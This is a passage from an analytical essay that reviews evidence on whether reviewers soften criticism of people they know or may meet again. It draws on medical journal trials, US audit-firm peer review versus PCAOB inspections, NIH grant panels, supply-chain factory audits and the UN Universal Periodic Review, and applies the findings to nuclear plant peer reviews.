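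### When reviewers sign their names

Authors can't retaliate against a referee whose name they don't know. Medical journals traditionally kept referees anonymous for this reason among others, but several editors came to think it unjust for authors to be judged by people they couldn't identify. The BMJ, a large general medical journal, tested the alternative in 1998. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent each of 125 papers to two referees. They randomly chose one to be named to the authors and kept the other anonymous. Two editors, who did not know which referee had been named, scored each review's quality from 1 to 5.

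The average scores were almost identical, at 3.09 for named referees and 3.06 for anonymous ones. The main difference was in willingness to take part, with 35% of the referees the journal first approached declining if they would be named and 23% if they could stay anonymous.

A British psychiatry journal later randomised 408 reviews to be signed or unsigned, using referees who had agreed to sign if asked. Signed reviews were more courteous, scoring 4.51 out of 5 for tone against 4.27, and scored slightly higher on the same kind of quality scale. Referees also spent about 24 minutes longer on them. But only 18% of signed reviews recommended rejection, compared with 33% of unsigned ones.

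At the BMJ, a further trial dealt with publicity. van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, compared referees whose names only the authors would see with referees who knew that their signed reviews might also appear online. In all three trials, the referees who were more exposed made more favourable recommendations, meaning publication or, in the psychiatry trial, anything short of rejection:

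| Trial | Less exposed referees | More exposed referees |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1998 | Anonymous: 51% favourable | Named to the authors: 56% |
| Psychiatry journal | Anonymous: 67% | Named to the authors: 82% |
| BMJ, 1999–2000 | Named to the authors only: 57% | Signed review might appear online: 62% |

Only the psychiatry difference is too large to put down to chance. But the BMJ trials don't show that naming reviewers is harmless. In the 1998 trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 9 points in one direction to 19 in the other, so the data are compatible with either no effect or one as large as in psychiatry.

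It is less clear whether the signed reviews were too soft, since the anonymous referees may have been too harsh, and those who signed may have taken more care and judged the papers more fairly. The quality scale can't settle this because a review can score well and still be wrong, as van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledged in 1999. They cite another trial in which 221 referees commented on the same paper. Those who knew that the authors would learn their names were no better at detecting its errors than those who stayed anonymous. Signing may therefore change what referees recommend without helping them find more errors.

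The size of the field may explain why the psychiatry result was stronger. The BMJ invited authors and referees to report any harm from open review, and in nearly five years it received one report. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggested that feuds are less likely in general medicine because referees come from a wide pool, and they urged smaller, more specialised journals to run their own trials. One psychiatry journal is not enough to establish a pattern, but its result fits the idea that people are more careful about criticising someone they are likely to meet again.

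Refusals to sign also do more harm in a small field. In the earlier model, if a third of a pool of 15 operators dropped out rather than sign their reviews, the chance of a return visit would rise from about 20% to about 30%. Losing these reviewers does not necessarily lower the quality of reviews, however. The psychiatry journal also scored 57 reviews by referees who had refused to sign, and these were worse on average than both the signed and the unsigned reviews in the trial.

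A reviewer who spends two weeks walking around a plant with its managers cannot be anonymous. Anonymity could work for reviews done on paper, or for private ratings like eBay's. For site visits, the BMJ's trial of publishing reviews is more relevant, since its referees had already given up their anonymity. Publication made them spend 25 minutes longer on a review, with no clear effect on its quality or verdict. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants reviewers to sign public reports. But 55% of the referees approached declined to take part, so those who did may have been unusually comfortable with openness.

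### When reviewers compete

Removing friendliness does not necessarily make reviewers accurate. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) describes a laboratory game in which participants produced creative work and judged one another's submissions, with stronger or weaker incentives to compete. According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, the game had 144 players and was designed as a simplified version of scientific publishing. Competition made the work more innovative and diverse, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that players marked down rivals to improve their own chances. More work was rejected as a result, but the accepted work was no better.

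Reviewers respond to rivalry by becoming harsher, as theory predicts, and the extra harshness did not help to pick out the good work. Nuclear operators have less to gain from harshness than the players in the experiment did, since a bad report on one plant seldom wins customers for another, so the result matters more for industries in which companies sell competing products. Art is also unusually easy to mark down unfairly, because nobody can prove that a drawing deserved a higher score.

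Reviewers have less room for favouritism or spite when there is a right answer. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* reports a game in which players solved problems like those in a graduate admissions test and accepted or rejected one another's solutions. In one version, they knew who was reviewing their work. Cooperation was associated with more accurate reviewing. A plant review includes questions close to test problems, such as whether a valve leaks, and questions that depend more on judgement, as art criticism does, such as whether managers encourage staff to raise concerns. Collegiality probably does more damage to reviews of the second kind of question.

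### Why inspectors may behave differently

In the Airbnb and Cologne experiments, people were less critical when the other side could answer their ratings. In the Gujarat experiment, changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors made them more honest. The experimenters assigned the rules at random, so these effects are causal, and the Gujarat effect appeared among professionals doing their ordinary work.

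These experiments mostly concern what reviewers report rather than what they detect. Buyers in the Cologne laboratory knew exactly how good their items were, so the experiment tested only whether they would admit it. Gujarat's auditors may also have detected more under the new rules, because they had stopped making up readings instead of taking them. None of these experiments involved a fault that reviewers had learned to regard as normal, so they provide no evidence about shared blind spots.

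Larger stakes could make inspectors more or less willing to criticize. The Cologne students earned about €17.55 each. An inspector who leaves out a serious weakness might contribute to an accident, which gives him a much stronger reason to speak than any student had, but he also has to consider his career and his employer's next review. If the benefits and drawbacks of speaking all grew in proportion, the decision in the earlier model would stay the same. The experiments don't show which would grow faster.

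The effects of timing and personal contact are easier to judge. An eBay seller could retaliate the same day, whereas offended staff at a plant might wait years for a chance to do so and never get one. But eBay traders were usually strangers dealing at a distance, while a plant reviewer works beside his counterpart for two weeks and then has to tell him what is wrong with his department. The rating experiments therefore probably overstate how much retaliation matters in plant reviews and understate how much courtesy does.

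An industry could test whether its reviewers soften their reports because they fear a return visit. WANO, for example, could tell a random half of its reviewers, before they travel, that nobody from the host company will take part in the next review of their own plant, and then compare the reports. If reviewers with that guarantee wrote harsher reports, fear of the return visit would be a cause of the softening. If both groups' reports were equally mild, a ban on return reviews would probably achieve little.

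## Accounting firms: peer reviews compared with later outside inspections

Nobody has run that trial. The best statistical evidence comes from US accounting. Audit firms there had reviewed one another for about 25 years when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, whose inspectors began visiting the same firms in May 2004. In 472 of the first 545 inspections to produce a report, the firm already had a peer review on file, according to Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*. Unlike WANO's reports, the peer reviews were public, and so is part of each inspection report, so researchers can compare what colleagues wrote about a firm with what outsiders wrote about it a few years later.

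### How the firms reviewed one another

The accounting profession adopted peer review largely to avoid government inspection. After a series of accounting frauds in the 1970s, one congressional subcommittee wanted a public agency to inspect auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, responded in 1977 with a voluntary peer review programme. According to Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, AICPA members first voted against making reviews compulsory. They accepted in January 1988, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, threatened to start its own inspections. By 2001 about 1,200 firms belonged to the AICPA's section for auditors of public companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The board, which was funded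 by the firms' dues, monitored the programme on the public's behalf.

Every three years, a review team interviewed a firm's staff, read its manuals and went through the working papers from a sample of its audits. Working papers are the notes and evidence that an auditor keeps to support his conclusions. The team did not redo the audits. It judged whether the firm had a sound system of quality control and followed it, and it gave one opinion for the whole firm. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 of these opinions, nearly all the latest available for each firm between 1997 and 2003:

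| Opinion | What the reviewers had found | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weakness | 453 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | More than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards | 507 |
| Modified | A serious weakness, meaning evidence that it had broken them | 34 |
| Adverse | Very serious weaknesses | 7 |

A firm could ask the AICPA to put together a team, use an association of accounting firms, or hire another firm. In this sample, 914 firms hired another firm, 73 used an association and 14 had an AICPA team. The AICPA forbade reciprocal reviews, so a firm could not review its own reviewer. Hilary and Lennox found no breach of this rule.

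The ban, however, applies only to two firms reviewing each other. If A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, all three comply, but each still depends on the goodwill of the others. This mattered most for the largest firms, then known as the Big Five, because few others had the staff to review them. In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, and KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young.

Firms could also hide weaknesses from an honest reviewer. Löhlein cites a survey by Russell and Armitage in which almost half the firms admitted working on the papers for audits selected for review before handing them over. One in five had been able to choose an audit for review, and most of those chose one unlikely to attract criticism. Such concealment lowers the share of weaknesses that reviewers notice, even when they don't soften their criticism.

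### Why a simple count misleads

The PCAOB's inspectors are not current employees of audit firms, and the firms have no say in who inspects them. Fees on public companies fund the PCAOB. If peer reviewers had been soft, one would expect these inspectors to find more weaknesses, and at first sight they did. Lennox and Pittman counted an average of 1.34 weaknesses in the 545 inspection reports and 0.98 in 1,982 peer reviews.

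They warn against reading much into this, because peer reviewers and the PCAOB count different things. A peer reviewer recorded a problem only if it affected the firm's audits systematically, whereas the PCAOB lists each serious defect in each audit it samples. It samples more audits at bigger firms, so it finds more defects there. The 22 reports on firms with at least 100 public clients average 10.5 weaknesses each. Without those 22, the PCAOB's average falls to about 0.96, almost the same as the peer reviewers'.

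That near-match also doesn't show that the peers were as strict as the inspectors. A third of the weaknesses in the peer reviews concerned quality control systems, and the PCAOB leaves such weaknesses out of the public part of its reports if the firm fixes them within a year. If one counts only problems with the audits themselves, the peer average is 0.65. The inspectors look either twice as strict as the peers or no stricter, depending on what one counts.

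Trends over time are also hard to interpret. According to Löhlein, the average number of weaknesses in unmodified peer reviews fell from 3.06 in the early 1980s to 1.04 around 2000. Friendlier reviewers are one possible explanation, but the decline is poor evidence of collegiality because PCAOB reports, which come from outside inspectors, also became milder over the years.

### Which reviewers were lenient

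Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, avoided much of this problem. She compared the last peer review of each of 407 firms with its first PCAOB report, and tested whether the gap between the two depended on who had done the peer review. Differences in what the two systems count, and any general improvement in auditing after Enron, affect every firm, so they cannot easily explain why the gap is wider for some reviewers than for others.

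Firms that chose their own reviewers tended to receive peer opinions more favourable than their later PCAOB reports, as did firms whose chosen reviewers probably had earlier ties to them. Anantharaman concludes that some firms had obtained "friendly" reviews. This is the closest thing in any industry to a direct statistical sign of collegial capture, because reviewers' probable ties to a firm predict how far their opinions differed from its later PCAOB report.

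This evidence is not conclusive. Firms were not assigned to reviewers at random, and the outside inspections came later and covered only audits of public companies. A firm might have deteriorated in between, though it is hard to see why firms with connected reviewers would have deteriorated more. The comparison between chosen and assigned reviewers is weaker still, because hardly any firms took an assigned team. If AICPA teams were as rare among Anantharaman's 407 firms as in Hilary and Lennox's sample, only about six firms had one.

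She also found that reviewers who knew the relevant industry were less likely to give such favourable opinions. A reviewer who has never audited a bank may approve a poor bank audit because he doesn't recognise it as poor. Some of the apparent friendliness may therefore have been ignorance, which has a different remedy. Knowledgeable reviewers presumably had at least as much in common with the people they reviewed, yet they were stricter, so the benefits of expertise seem to have outweighed any harm from familiarity in this setting.

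Reviewers from the same area were harsher still, and their opinions tended to be more negative than the later PCAOB reports. Hilary and Lennox had already found that reviewers gave worse opinions to competitors, defined as firms within a certain distance or other national firms. The effect was about twice as large when the cut-off was 50 miles as when it was 150. Local rivals may have acted out of spite, since they stand to gain clients from a bad opinion. If so, later inspections should confirm fewer of their criticisms, which is roughly what Anantharaman's comparison shows. But she also has evidence that local reviewers knew more about the particular firm, so they may have found real problems that the inspectors missed. The firm could also have fixed the problems before the inspectors came. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing which individual findings were correct.

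This complicates the idea that closeness makes reviewers lenient. Accountants in the same town probably know each other socially, which ought to make them gentler, but competition or local knowledge appears to have outweighed that effect.

Hilary and Lennox also report that the firms that reviewed others, about a fifth of the total, received clearly better opinions themselves. Reviewers may have favored one another, or good firms may have been more likely to be hired as reviewers. Firms that carried out many reviews were no more lenient than firms that carried out few. If reviewers had been softening their opinions to win business, one might have expected those that did the most reviews to be the most lenient.

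The AICPA's own teams gave less favorable opinions than the other reviewers did, but there were only 14 of these teams. An older study by Wallace, described by Löhlein, examined 352 reviews from 1980 to 1986 and found no relation between the type of reviewer and the number of findings. Wallace concluded that the process was reliable. Her data come from the voluntary period, when the firms taking part may have had less to hide. She also had no later inspections to compare the reviews with, so her result is weaker evidence than Anantharaman's.

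### What a reviewer stood to lose

The AICPA had banned reciprocal reviews, so any reasons reviewers had to be lenient must mostly have been different ones. One was that the firm could replace them. Lennox and Pittman examined 907 cases in which they could identify who carried out two consecutive reviews of the same firm. Firms changed reviewer after 18 of 26 modified or adverse opinions (69%), compared with 283 of 881 better opinions (32%).

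Some of those 18 firms may have changed reviewer because the relationship had broken down, or because they honestly thought the opinion unfair. Lennox and Pittman also found only weak evidence that firms got better opinions by switching or staying as they did than they would have by doing the opposite. Still, reviewers could see that firms usually changed reviewer after a bad grade. As with the auditors in Gujarat, the organisation being examined chose its next examiner.

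Once the grade was taken into account, the number of weaknesses in the previous review did not clearly affect whether a firm changed reviewer. Firms seem to have tolerated criticisms much better than a bad grade. A reviewer who wanted to keep the work could therefore list the weaknesses honestly but soften the review by giving a generous grade. In Hilary and Lennox's sample, 67 opinions contained four or more weaknesses, and 52 of those were unmodified.

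Several small weaknesses need not add up to a serious one, so this does not prove that the grades were too kind. But the boundary between grades left a lot of room for judgement. Evidence that a firm had broken the standards called for a modified opinion, while a mere possibility that it had did not. One unmodified opinion included the comment that "several financial statements did not include all the disclosures required". To an outsider, this sounds like evidence of a breach, though the reviewer might reply that the missing disclosures were minor. An accountant could defend either grade, and the experiments on buyers' ratings suggest that softening is most likely in such cases.

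Hilary and Lennox also read every letter in which a firm responded to its review, and found none that disagreed with the reviewer. They take this as a sign that the weaknesses were real, but the letters would also contain no disagreement if reviewers reported only the weaknesses that firms were prepared to accept.

### How an opinion can be lenient and still useful

The main evidence in the programme's favour is that clients responded to its opinions. In the year after a clean opinion, the average firm's number of public clients rose by 3.5%. It fell by 0.3% after an unmodified opinion with weaknesses and by 6.8% after a modified or adverse one. Of the 41 firms with the two worst grades, 12 lost clients on balance and two gained them.

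Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinion and client changes in the year before it came out, so clients do not seem to have been leaving bad firms already. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal monitoring, but not to ones visible in the financial statements. The opinions also matched other signs of quality. Firms whose clients had faced SEC enforcement over misleading accounts were less likely to have clean opinions. Löhlein cites a later study by Casterella and colleagues, who used an insurer's files and found that firms with more weaknesses in their peer reviews were more likely to face malpractice claims.

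The PCAOB appears to have trusted the reviews enough to inspect the most heavily criticised firms first. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12% of those it inspected in 2004 had a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. Lennox and Pittman found that, after controlling for firm size, PCAOB inspectors reported more weaknesses at firms with such opinions.

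Reviewers can grade too generously and still separate good firms from bad ones, so these findings are compatible with Anantharaman's result. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 firms have a serious weakness, and that reviewers give a bad grade only to the worst 40. A client who sees a bad grade then knows the firm has a serious weakness, and is right to leave. But 110 of the other 960 firms, or 11.5%, also have one, which is only slightly better than the 15% the client would have assumed without any review. The reviewers' opinions would still look credible in a study of client changes, even though almost three-quarters of the firms that deserved a bad grade didn't get one.

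These figures are invented, apart from the rough share of bad grades, but they show that the market test can't rule out leniency. Leniency makes bad grades more informative and other grades less informative. Clients could allow for it if every reviewer were equally lenient, but not when it depends on ties they don't know about. Hilary and Lennox suggest that some clients mistook a clean opinion from a friendly reviewer for a sign of quality.

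There is also evidence that the grades were less informative than client behaviour suggests. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, Gunny and Zhang examined whether each kind of report could distinguish good auditors from bad ones. According to Lennox and Pittman's summary of an early version, auditors whose PCAOB reports disclosed breaches of accounting rules had clients with less reliable earnings figures. Peer review opinions showed no significant link of that kind.

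Löhlein reviewed 47 studies of the two systems and rates the peer reviewers' expertise as high but their independence as impaired. That seems a fair reading, though he notes that hardly anyone has directly studied the expertise of review teams. These comparisons also can't reveal a blind spot shared by the whole profession, because the PCAOB's inspectors had themselves spent an average of 12 years in public practice.

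### Deloitte's review of Andersen

Peer review lost its political support because of Deloitte's reviews of Arthur Andersen. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. In 2001 it examined 240 audits and again reported no problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its 2001 conclusions, Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years.

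Deloitte extended the review to Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron and had not been in the original sample. There and in three other offices, Deloitte's team examined how Andersen handled the issues behind Enron's corrections, such as special purpose entities, the separate companies through which Enron had kept debts off its books. But the team did not examine the Enron audits themselves, because the programme's standards typically excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

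The result was an unmodified opinion, published around the time of Enron's bankruptcy, but it came with criticisms. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* lists problems with the documentation of some procedures, communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. Andersen said it had dealt with these points or would. Shortly afterwards, it admitted that staff had shredded documents about Enron.

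Deloitte could neither find nor play down weaknesses in audits that its review did not cover, so this is not proof that it protected a colleague. A firm with thousands of clients can have an adequate quality control system and still do a terrible audit of one of them. The Public Oversight Board's staff also spent about 700 hours watching the review, visited most of the offices while Deloitte was there, and agreed with the opinion. Their agreement could mean that the opinion was reasonable on the evidence Deloitte had, or that they shared Deloitte's idea of what was acceptable. The board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been an Andersen partner until 1981.

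People also remember this review because of what happened to the firm, while favourable reviews that no scandal followed get little attention. The case is therefore little evidence of how often reviewers held back what they knew. It does show that a thorough, closely supervised peer review can approve a firm in the middle of one of the worst audit failures in US history. It also exposes a flaw in the rules. Lawsuits tend to follow bad audits, so excluding audits that are under litigation removes many of the ones reviewers most need to see.

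An experiment described by Löhlein makes Deloitte's opinion harder to defend. In it, 49 experienced auditors reviewed another auditor's work, and those who had heard of an allegation against the firm judged the work more harshly. The whole profession had heard of Enron by the time Deloitte wrote its opinion. If Deloitte's reviewers reacted like the auditors in the experiment, the news should have made them stricter, but they still issued an unmodified opinion.

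The large firms could be severe with one another. In the same season, Ernst & Young gave a modified opinion to McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm, because McGladrey had not checked some audits carefully enough at practices it had recently taken over. None of the resulting substandard audits involved a public company, so the criticism was probably less damaging than it sounds.

### The shelved report and the board's verdict

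The SEC may once have had better evidence. Its staff regularly read the peer reviewers' working papers, so they could compare the reviewers' notes with the published reviews. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002) relayed a January 2002 Wall Street Journal report that the staff had drafted a study of the Big Five's peer reviews. The staff had often found what they considered major mistakes, which the final assessments often ignored.

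If the reviewers saw those mistakes and left them out, they softened their criticism in the strict sense, and in several reviews rather than one. But the only public account is a newspaper's second-hand one, which doesn't make clear whether the reviewers noticed the mistakes. Arthur Levitt, who sponsored the study, left as SEC chairman, and a spokeswoman said the study "just petered out" under his successor, Harvey Pitt. Pitt had earlier worked as a lawyer for all of the Big Five, but the Journal had no specific information that he cancelled the study.

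In its final report before it disbanded in 2002, the Public Oversight Board maintained that peer review still improved firms' quality control, but it wanted the largest firms to stop reviewing one another. For smaller firms, it proposed that a new independent body should choose and pay the reviewers, and be their client. In a passage that Hilary and Lennox quote, the board wrote that the process had lost credibility because people saw it as "clubby" and not rigorous enough. This is a judgement about reputation, but the board had monitored the reviews for 25 years and probably would not have recommended abolishing them for the largest firms if it had thought the reputation wholly undeserved.

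The board's experience shows how hard it is to supervise the people who fund you. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules requiring auditors to be independent of their clients. The board began preparing special reviews to see whether other large firms had the same problem. That May, the profession refused to fund them. It also rejected a proposal to make the board, instead of the reviewed firm, the reviewers' primary client. The SEC later proposed new arrangements in the Federal Register (2002), citing the board's ineffectiveness and doubts about the independence of peer review.

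### What the outsiders published, and what peers still review

Replacing peer reviewers with public inspectors did not give clients better information in every respect. Lennox and Pittman found that peer review opinions affected firms' client numbers, but they detected no such effect from PCAOB reports. They attribute the difference to the format of PCAOB reports, which give no overall grade and leave most criticism of quality control out of the public part. However, Löhlein cites two studies, by Daugherty and colleagues and by Abbott and colleagues, in which clients were more likely to dismiss small auditors after bad inspection reports.

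Audit firms often contest the inspectors' findings, but they never contested their peer reviewers' findings in the letters that Hilary and Lennox read. In the surveys and letters that Löhlein reviews, firms with serious deficiencies were especially likely to question the inspectors' technical knowledge. These firms had an obvious motive, but a few outside critics have also described inspectors who overlooked the riskiest parts of an audit. Congress may have given up some expertise to gain independence. Even so, Löhlein finds that most studies link the inspections to better audits, partly because many weak small firms stopped auditing public companies.

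Peer review continues for audits of private companies. From 2004, reviewers in the programme for public-company auditors no longer examined the audits that the PCAOB covers, and public companies took less notice of the reviewers' opinions. Many firms left the programme, especially those that had received bad opinions. If the most criticised firms leave a voluntary scheme, the remaining reports will look better even if no reviewer has become softer and no firm has improved.

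The PCAOB doesn't inspect private-company audits, so its reports can't be used to repeat Anantharaman's comparison for them. Other public bodies' checks could be used instead. In the 1980s the Texas Education Agency checked audits of school districts itself. Deis and Giroux, whose work Löhlein summarises, used 308 of these checks and found that firms in the voluntary peer review programme did better audits than firms outside it, though better firms may have been more willing to join. An agency with records like these could also compare its findings with what each firm's peer reviewer had written.

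## Science, medicine, factories and governments: do ties to the reviewed reduce criticism?

In accounting, reviewers with probable ties to a firm were gentler than the later inspectors, while Anantharaman found that reviewers who knew the industry were stricter. The same reviewer often has both ties and knowledge, so he may write a mild opinion as a favour to a friend or because he knows the work is better than it looks. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of the work's actual quality, and research funding is one of the few fields that has one.

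### Favouritism and inside knowledge on grant panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has committees of working scientists score grant applications. The economist Danielle Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked 93,558 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This comparison excludes most personal friends, because NIH rules bar an applicant's co-authors, colleagues and former supervisors from discussing the application or voting on it. The close reviewers mainly work on similar problems and find the applicant's results useful.

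Good scientists get cited more, so comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would not separate favour from merit. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of "permanent" members. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 13 "temporary" ones. The two groups had similar publication records, and many people served in both roles at different times. But permanent members had more influence, partly because each typically assessed eight to ten applications in advance, compared with one or two for a temporary member.

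Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, so many publish it whether or not they win. She matched each application to the applicant's papers on the same topic that came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them, then counted those papers' later citations.

In simplified form, her test was

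chance of funding = a + b × ties + c × quality + d × (ties × quality).

Here b reflects favouritism, the advantage that ties bring regardless of the project's quality, and d reflects inside knowledge. If decisions follow quality more closely when an influential member knows the applicant's field, d is positive.

Li found both favouritism and better-informed judgement. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised her chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributes about 0.5 points of this to favouritism, equal to the gain from a quarter of a standard deviation more quality. But decisions also responded over 50% more strongly to quality when a permanent member had cited the applicant. When Li simulated committees that ignored these ties, about 2.7% of decisions changed, and the funded research produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and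 citations. The benefit of members' knowledge therefore slightly outweighed the harm from favouritism, although Li qualifies this with "weakly" in the abstract of the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017).

One rival explanation is that reviewers only look biased, because they recognise good work in their own field that other scientists undervalue. Li has a good answer to this: funding would then follow citations less closely for applicants with close reviewers, but it followed them more closely. Li's method can separate favouritism from expertise, but it can't detect a mistake the whole field shares, because citations come from the same community as the reviewers. If a field is wrong about which problems matter, its reviewers will fund the wrong projects, its researchers will cite them, and the reviewers will look like experts in Li's test.

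In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also worries that students from minorities or rural institutions may never apply if a field looks "clubby".

Closeness can even make reviewers harsher when they don't know whose work they are judging. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, describes an experiment with blinded reviews in which evaluators gave worse ratings to proposals closer to their own expertise. Perhaps expertise makes reviewers more critical, while knowing the applicant's name makes them kinder. That would fit the NIH result, since NIH reviewers know the name, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

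### Referees and their schools of thought

Grant reviewers have to predict how research will turn out, which leaves plenty of room for taste. Referees for the journal PLOS ONE judge only whether a finished study is scientifically valid, and the journal publishes everything that passes, so authors don't compete for space. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts that the journal received in 2011 and 2012. They measured how far each referee was from the manuscript's authors in the network of scientists who have published together. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. They put everyone further away in a single group.

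Referees' recommendations ran from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Across all manuscripts, referees scored papers about 0.22 points higher for each step closer they were to the authors. When Teplitskiy and colleagues compared referees of the same manuscript, the difference halved to 0.11. About half of the apparent favouritism therefore came from which papers went to which referees, probably because editors tended to send better or more conventional papers to people close to the authors. In a study of power plants that couldn't compare two reviewers of the same plant, the whole difference would look like favouritism.

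Even with other characteristics held at their average, Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that a co-author would recommend rejection 7.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for a distant referee.

Friendship does not explain the whole pattern. Referees two steps away in the co-authorship network may never have met the authors and have little to gain by helping them, yet they were still 0.09 points more favourable than referees further away. Co-authors were 0.14 points more favourable than referees two steps away, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that people who are close in the network often belong to the same "school of thought", meaning that they share assumptions about which methods can be trusted. For example, a referee who records the activity of single neurons may sincerely find a similar study more convincing than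 one based on a computer model.

The researchers call their evidence suggestive and accept that ordinary favouritism surely plays some part. Authors had nominated more than half of the co-authors who refereed their papers, presumably because they expected sympathy. In a small field, a stranger's goodwill may also be worth having. Nobody measured whether the manuscripts were valid, so the distant referees may have been too harsh rather than the close ones too kind.

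If they are right, conflict-of-interest rules would solve only part of the problem in other industries too. Engineers who operate the same reactor design form something like a school of thought, even if they have never met. Banning return reviews, or reviews of former colleagues, would not change the assumptions they share.

However, closeness and the referee's prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation between referees of the same manuscript. Agreement between referees was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Which referee an author happened to get mattered much more than how close that referee was.

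### Factory inspectors who come back

Clothing, toy and electronics brands pay auditing companies to check whether their suppliers employ children, underpay workers or block fire exits. The auditors aren't peers of the factory managers, who will never inspect them in return, so any effect of familiarity must come from something other than reciprocity or a shared trade.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, and about 0.3 fewer (4%) if one of the team had inspected the factory before.

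The main rival explanation is that factories improve. Inspectors found on average 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, and 2.8 fewer in its fourth. An inspector can only return for a later audit, so Short and colleagues controlled for whether an audit was the factory's second, third and so on. The company told them that it chose inspectors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably didn't send familiar inspectors to the better factories on purpose. This is weaker than random assignment, but it makes the result fairly credible.

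Returning inspectors may have recorded fewer problems because they had become friendly with the managers and softened their findings. Or they may have looked again at whatever they had checked last time and missed problems that a newcomer would have noticed. Short and colleagues suggest both explanations but concede that their data can't distinguish between them. Rotating inspectors would help in either case.

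Familiarity was also one of the smaller influences on what inspectors recorded:

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had inspected the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
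| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |

Two extra training courses would therefore roughly offset the effect of a returning inspector. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although the gain shrank as experience grew. Some studies of government inspectors, however, had found experienced officials less strict. One suggested reason is that they feel confident enough to overlook low-risk violations, so a lower count may sometimes reflect better judgement.

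### Governments that review their allies

In the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records and make public recommendations. This resembles nuclear peer review more closely in one respect, since every participant can be both reviewer and reviewed. One would expect governments to criticise their rivals and spare their allies.

Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found in the scheme's records that governments tended to criticise adversaries on issues that threaten the ruling regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. An ally might recommend spending more on girls' schools and leave the country's rivals to raise the issue of political prisoners.

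Counting criticisms alone could miss this kind of softening completely. A team reviewing a power plant could list the usual number of areas for improvement, all about labelling and housekeeping, without mentioning that the station manager punishes people for bringing bad news. But it's impossible to tell from the pattern alone who is distorting the record. Adversaries may exaggerate the sensitive problems, and allies may choose safer topics because they think they can achieve something there.

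There is some reason to take that defence seriously. Terman and Voeten (2018), who regard criticism in the review as selective and politicised, nevertheless found that governments accepted recommendations from states with which they had strategic ties more often than substantially identical ones from other states. Accepting a recommendation is easy, and a government may do so just to please an ally, so this doesn't show that anyone's human rights improved. But it suggests that criticism from an ally can achieve more than the same criticism from another state, if the ally is willing to make it. For example, if a government accepted four of ten criticisms from other states, its allies could match that with only six criticisms if it accepted four of them.

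Whether such a review works also depends on its purpose. In *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, Carraro (2019) asks how far people see the review as achieving several goals, including putting pressure on states, helping them learn and giving an accurate picture of their performance. A review by allies could help a government learn and still give everyone else a misleading picture. Surveys and interviews with officials about five reviews between governments indicate that the pressure officials feel from other governments and from the public varies. Neither the subject of the review nor the organisation running it explains the variation.

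Publicity gives reviewers an audience, though it might also make them more honest. In *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, Carraro and Jongen used an online survey and 43 interviews to study how transparency affects the authority of two UN peer reviews, and they note that several scholars see possible drawbacks to transparency. A public review gives governments a reason to attack rivals and avoid embarrassing allies, so Terman and Byun's result may not apply to confidential reviews of power plants.

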